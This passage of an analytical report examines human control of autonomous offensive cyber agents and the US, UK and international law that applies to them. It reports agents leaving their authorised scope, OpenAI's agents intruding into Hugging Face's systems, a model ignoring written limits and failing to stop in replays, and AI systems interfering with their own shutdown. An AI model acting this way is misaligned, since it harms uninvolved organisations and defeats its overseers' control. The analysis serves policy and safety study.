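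Operators may not control an agent even when they are connected to it. Just Security describes three ways operators could lose control of highly autonomous agents: the agent pursues something its operators did not intend, an opponent exploits it, or several agents interact badly.

### Four forms of human control

People can control an agent in several ways, which reduce different dangers:

| Form of control | Dangers it reduces most | Main cost |
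|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Wrong target, escalation | Most of the agent's speed, and a great deal of human attention |
| Approval at critical points | Escalation, irreversible damage | Some delay, and the need to identify those points in advance |
| Limits on targets, time and effects | Spread, lost contact | Missed opportunities when the limits are too strict |
| Supervision with power to stop | Spread, repeated mistakes | Constant attention and a reliable connection |

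**Approval of each step** lets a person prevent any mistake they notice, but someone who has already approved 150 harmless actions may not look closely at the next one. Dotterrer and colleagues expect that the information agents produce will probably overwhelm the people who have to sort it. Involving a person also doesn't guarantee that the work stays in scope, since most of the people who worked with a language model in Yu and colleagues' experiment went outside it.

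**Approval at critical points** lets people focus on the decisions that matter most, such as entering another organisation's network or deleting data, but these points can be hard to recognise. Software can require approval before any deletion, but an agent may not detect that it has entered another organisation's network. Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents could flag decisions in which they have low confidence. This would miss mistakes made with high confidence, such as when an agent wrongly classifies a real company as fictional.

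**Limits set in advance** can still work after contact is lost, unlike the other three. An operator could allow an agent to attack one named server, disable it without deleting anything, and run for no more than six hours. In a test, the evaluator can block connections at the edge of the range, but an attacker does not control the firewalls on an opponent's network, so the limits must be deployed with the agent. Software that checks each action before it runs would be more reliable than written instructions, which Mythos 5 sometimes ignored in AISI's replays.

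**Supervision** lets the agent work at full speed while a person watches. Militaries often call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the person approves actions. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* quotes Eubank as saying that the Army does both. Supervision usually helps only after something has gone wrong. If an agent acts every ten seconds and its supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent takes about 30 more actions in that time. Regular reports from the agent may also reveal it to defenders, so an operator who wants secrecy has a reason to supervise it less.

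For most attacks, the best approach is probably to combine strict limits enforced by software, human approval before any irreversible action, and supervision for as long as the connection lasts. Only the software limits would constrain an agent on an isolated network, so they should be much tighter.

### Does the pressure for autonomy feed itself?

Dotterrer and colleagues argue that the problems of controlling cyber agents reinforce one another. They call the result a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. The cycle works like this:

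1. Agents are unreliable, hard to understand and open to manipulation, so operators do not trust them.
2. Organisations without that trust delay using agents, and gain little experience on which to base good rules.
3. Without good rules, advances in the technology reach opponents as easily as defenders.
4. Opponents who adopt agents put pressure on everyone else to deploy their own before solving the original problems.

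The last step is plausible, and it helps to explain why an army might deploy an agent it does not fully trust. But in this cycle distrust delays deployment while competition speeds it up, and the paper does not show which effect is stronger. Its hypothesis is informed by three months of weekly discussions among the researchers, their reading, and advice from anonymous experts, but nobody has yet tested it.

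The researchers also say opponents face "no comparable constraints" on adoption, which is probably too strong. Any government has reason to fear that an agent will attack its own country's companies, as NotPetya did in Russia, or start an unwanted conflict.

The paper describes agents as unable to sustain long, multi-stage attacks, but this is out of date: newer models have done so in AISI's hardened range. This removes one reason for caution without making agents easier to control. Organisations may therefore come to trust agents because they succeed more often, even if they are no better at staying within their limits.

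For the near term, the paper recommends that people direct the mission and make up for the offensive agents' weaknesses, while the agents contribute speed and scale. It also recommends working on the technical, human and legal problems at the same time, because progress on one may stall without progress on the others.

### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to "neutralize threats" is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger, who founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, gave as his reasons that AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets, and that in simulations they have been willing to kill to achieve their goals.

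The attacks are better evidence than simulations because they affected real organisations. A model in a simulation may treat a death as fictional, although the 2026 incidents showed that models can also mistake real targets for fictional ones.

Ceder reports that the Army watches agents perform routine tasks before it lets them work unsupervised. This is sensible, but success at routine tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when stuck on an opponent's network. ECHOTRIBBLE's requirement for "minimal human oversight" would also go well beyond the Army's current practice.

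Another reply is that people make mistakes too, especially under pressure. Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents may reduce errors caused by stress and comply better with the laws of war in some situations. They may be right, but the comparison should include the scale of the errors as well as their number. A thousand copies of one agent could all make the same mistake within minutes, while ten tired operators will probably make different mistakes at different times.

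Supporters can also argue that opponents will build such agents whatever the United States does. That is a strong reason to invest in fast defences but a weaker reason to build offensive agents, because an agent that hits the wrong systems could harm the country that launched it.

The most convincing reply is that a mandate can be much narrower than "neutralize threats". An agent ordered to disable one named server for six hours has little to interpret. If it is told to find and neutralize threats on a network, it must decide what counts as a threat, which machines belong to the enemy and how much damage is acceptable. Krueger's objection is much stronger against the broader order, particularly if nobody can reach the agent once it has begun.

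## Which laws and policies apply when an agent chooses the target?

Legislators and diplomats wrote most of the relevant law with human hackers and soldiers in mind. Different rules apply to a company testing its own network, a state in peacetime and an army at war, but all of them place duties on people, companies or states, not on the agent. The rules are hardest to apply when an agent attacks a target that no person chose.

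### Consent and its limits

A penetration test is lawful because the owner agreed to it. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorised if they have neither the right to control that access nor consent from someone who has that right. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also prohibits access "without authorization".

Owners can consent only to attacks on systems they control. In the earlier example of two servers called billing-01, the delivery company could authorise an attack on its own server but not on the payroll firm's, even if the written scope listed the address both servers used.

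Not every breach of scope is a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain certain information do not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. If an agent misuses a database it was allowed to open, the tester may have broken a contract but probably did not violate the CFAA. A tester whose agent breaks into a machine outside the scope cannot rely on that ruling, because nobody gave permission to enter the machine.

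### When nobody intended the intrusion

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person would be committing a crime if they knowingly broke into another organisation's systems the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's. When an agent does it, prosecutors have to show that the people who built or ran the agent had the necessary intent.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be liable for recklessness if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. They rely on a part of the CFAA that covers reckless damage but still requires the unauthorised access to be intentional. OpenAI may have been careless about containment, but it meant to keep its agents isolated. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that running the agents amounted to intentional access,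 and no court has yet decided how to measure intent in such a case.

The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite are only partly helpful, because neither defendant had tried to keep their software contained. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. The court required proof that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the damage. However, Morris had designed the program to enter other people's computers. In the other case, a carmaker had deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that allegedly caused damage.

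Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must show a violation, so they face the same problem with intent. They cannot sue under the Act for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim would not require intent, although US courts often restrict such claims when the only loss is financial.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. This seems overstated, because the order can make prosecution more likely but cannot change what a prosecutor has to prove.

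The UK has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be an offence. Another section already covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the accused knew they were acting without authorisation. A tester who honestly believed an agent was offline would probably not be guilty of either offence.

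Criminal liability therefore depends mostly on what the people involved knew and wanted:

| Situation | Criminal liability in the US and UK | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker sends an agent into a victim's network | Yes | The attacker wants unauthorised access, even if the agent picks the machines |
| An operator sees an agent leave its scope and lets it continue | Probably | The operator now knows about the intrusion |
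| A tester knowingly gives an agent internet access with its safeguards off | Unsettled | The tester may have foreseen an intrusion but did not want one |
| A tester connects an agent to the internet by mistake | Probably not | The tester neither wanted nor expected an intrusion |

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help them answer a charge of recklessness. But a record showing that staff predicted an escape and went ahead anyway would help a prosecutor.

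Victims also need to know whom to sue. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information about such incidents.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

An army at war does not need its enemy's consent to break into a network, but it must follow the law of armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known guide to how that law applies to computers. International experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is influential but does not bind states.

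The main rules restrict "attacks". The manual defines a cyber attack as an operation that is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. An agent that only copies files is therefore not usually carrying out an attack in the legal sense. Experts disagree about whether disabling a computer without breaking it is an attack. The majority view in the manual is that this counts as damage if the repair requires new physical parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a broader view and treats any operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict as an attack.

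*Distinction* means an army may direct attacks only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An agent's scan shows a machine's address, operating system and services, but a database of ammunition orders may look the same in that scan as a database of school meals.

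If a commander lists the target in advance, a person has made the legal judgement. An agent told to find military machines by itself needs to be extremely accurate. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 machines on a network are military, and the agent classifies 98 percent of each kind correctly. It will identify nearly all 20 military machines, but it will also mistake 2 percent of the 980 civilian ones, or about 20, for military machines, so about half of its targets will be civilian.

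*Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law provides no formula for this comparison. An agent might estimate how many patients would be affected if a hospital lost its records for a day, but the military advantage depends on the commander's wider plans, which the agent may not know. The commander could therefore set a strict limit beforehand, such as allowing the agent to disable only machines with no known civilian users.

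*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Agents could do some of this better than people because they can run many more checks than a hurried operator. Cancelling is harder if the operator has lost contact, because the agent must stop by itself. Mythos 5 often failed to do so in AISI's replays.

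### Dual-use networks and data

Military and civilian users often share networks. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, an object that serves both is a military objective, and harm to its civilian users counts in the proportionality assessment.

Suppose one server in a data centre runs an army's fuel orders and a clinic's appointments on separate virtual machines. Shutting down only the army's virtual machine would bring the same military advantage as shutting down the whole server, with less civilian harm, so the attacker should do that if it is feasible. But an agent working inside the army's virtual machine may be unable to discover that the clinic exists, so the people who send it would have to investigate the server's other users before launching it.

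Experts and states also disagree about whether data is an "object". Most of the manual's experts thought it was not, because the word ordinarily means something visible and tangible. On this view, the rule protecting civilian objects would not stop an agent from deleting a country's tax records if the computers still worked and the deletion caused no physical harm. The ICRC finds this hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law, and argues that records should not lose protection because they are stored on a computer instead of on paper. France treats civilian content data as protected, while Israel considers only tangible things to be objects.

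The ICRC's argument is more convincing about the harm, because losing tax or pension records could hurt civilians more than losing the computers that store them. Medical data has special protection under either view. Until states agree, a designer who wants an agent to be lawful everywhere would have to treat all civilian data as protected.

### Sovereignty, non-intervention and state responsibility

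States disagree about which cyber operations international law prohibits outside armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual* includes a rule against cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, for example by causing physical damage on its territory. The UK government rejected the idea of such a specific rule in 2018. It does accept the rule of *non-intervention*, which prohibits a state from using coercion in matters that another state has the right to decide for itself, such as how it runs its elections.

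This disagreement matters most when an agent makes a mistake. For example, a government's agent might be spying on a foreign ministry and accidentally destroy equipment at a nearby water company. According to the manual, the government would probably have violated the other state's sovereignty. If only non-intervention applies, the government may not have broken any rule, because it was not trying to coerce anyone.

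The law is clearer on whether a state is responsible for what its agent did. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the official conduct of its soldiers and officials even when they exceed their orders. The agent itself is neither, but the rules cover the officer who launches it, so a state could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming the software. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) for the NATO centre, examines how such general rules apply to this software.

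The rules of state responsibility do not generally require intent. Whether intent matters depends on the rule the state has broken, so a state could still have to pay compensation for an accident that is not a crime.

A state is also responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but that link is difficult to prove. The main public clue in the Taiwan case, the use of Simplified Chinese in the attackers' files, would not come close to proving it.

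### Does Directive 3000.09 cover cyber agents?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes the same exclusion.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text. The memorandum did not specifically require the update to cover cyber agents.

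If the 2023 directive did apply, a program such as ECHOTRIBBLE would have to meet extensive requirements. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. Developers must test the weapons against opponents who adapt. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. An agent on an isolated network could not reach an operator, so it would have to stop.

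The law of armed conflict still applies to military cyber agents. Federal law also requires the Pentagon to report the results of legal reviews of cyber weapons to Congress every quarter and to notify Congress within 48 hours of using one. A classified 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, set out how officials approve offensive cyber operations.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. NSPM-11 requires military AI to be "controllable" and keeps commanders accountable. Both set broad standards and do not include the directive's special approval process for autonomous weapons.

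A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". This is inaccurate even for physical weapons, because the directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The official's other claim, that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command and not the software, does fit the law of armed conflict.

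*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the 2023 version of the directive does not bind the CIA and that there was no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress is also considering the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to cut off users and shut the systems down. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

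Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill exempts incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but does not define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test the whole time. The government could reply that the test ended, for legal purposes, once the agents entered another company's live systems. Congress could settle this by limiting the exemption to effects that stay inside the test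 environment.

The bill may also conflict with NSPM-11, which directs agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on. If the Army used a commercial model on the developer's servers, the bill might require that the developer be able to shut it down, while NSPM-11 might require that the developer not have that ability. The military could avoid the conflict by running its own copy of the model, with its own off switch.

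Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It has not become law, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. Senator John Kennedy was due to introduce a separate kill switch bill in mid-September, but the Senate had no timetable for voting on it, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

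The government already has some power to force a model offline. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. Lawfare describes this as a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. The House bill would at least give companies a way to appeal, though they would have to comply during the appeal.

### Do cyber agents need new rules?

The best argument that existing law suffices is that it already regulates people and the effects they cause, whatever tools they use. A criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank's customers is as guilty as one who types every command, and an army may not attack a hospital's network with or without an agent. This argument is persuasive for deliberate attacks but weaker for accidents, because the main computer crimes depend on intent. Prosecuting war crimes raises a similar problem, since a commander may not have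 wanted or expected an agent to choose a civilian target.

Others want rules written for autonomous software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller change, which is to clarify the definitions within the existing directive.

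The strongest reason for specific rules is that general duties are hard to enforce without records. If an agent attacks a clinic, investigators need to know what it had observed and why it chose that target. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would also require ways for people to intervene and a database of failures and near misses, but describes its path through Congress as uncertain. The bill would also codify the review process of a directive that excludes cyber agents, so Congress would need to include them explicitly.

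Critics often object that detailed rules soon become outdated, and that a new crime of reckless release might discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring results, such as reliable containment and prompt reporting, instead of particular technical methods.

The third position is that states should ban some uses. In 2021, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It also recommended limits on the targets, duration and area of other autonomous weapons. The ICRC was thinking mainly of physical weapons, but its reasoning about unpredictable effects applies well to an agent that copies itself across networks and cannot be recalled, because no commander could properly judge the civilian harm before releasing it.

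The usual objection to a ban, that nobody could verify it, is serious for a ban on the software but less so for a ban on a particular use. A state can easily hide software, and the same agent may be a legitimate testing tool. The Senate bill would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, without banning the technology. States could similarly agree never to release a self-copying agent that they cannot recall. They could not inspect every military laboratory, but they might detect a violation from its effects, as they detected NotPetya.
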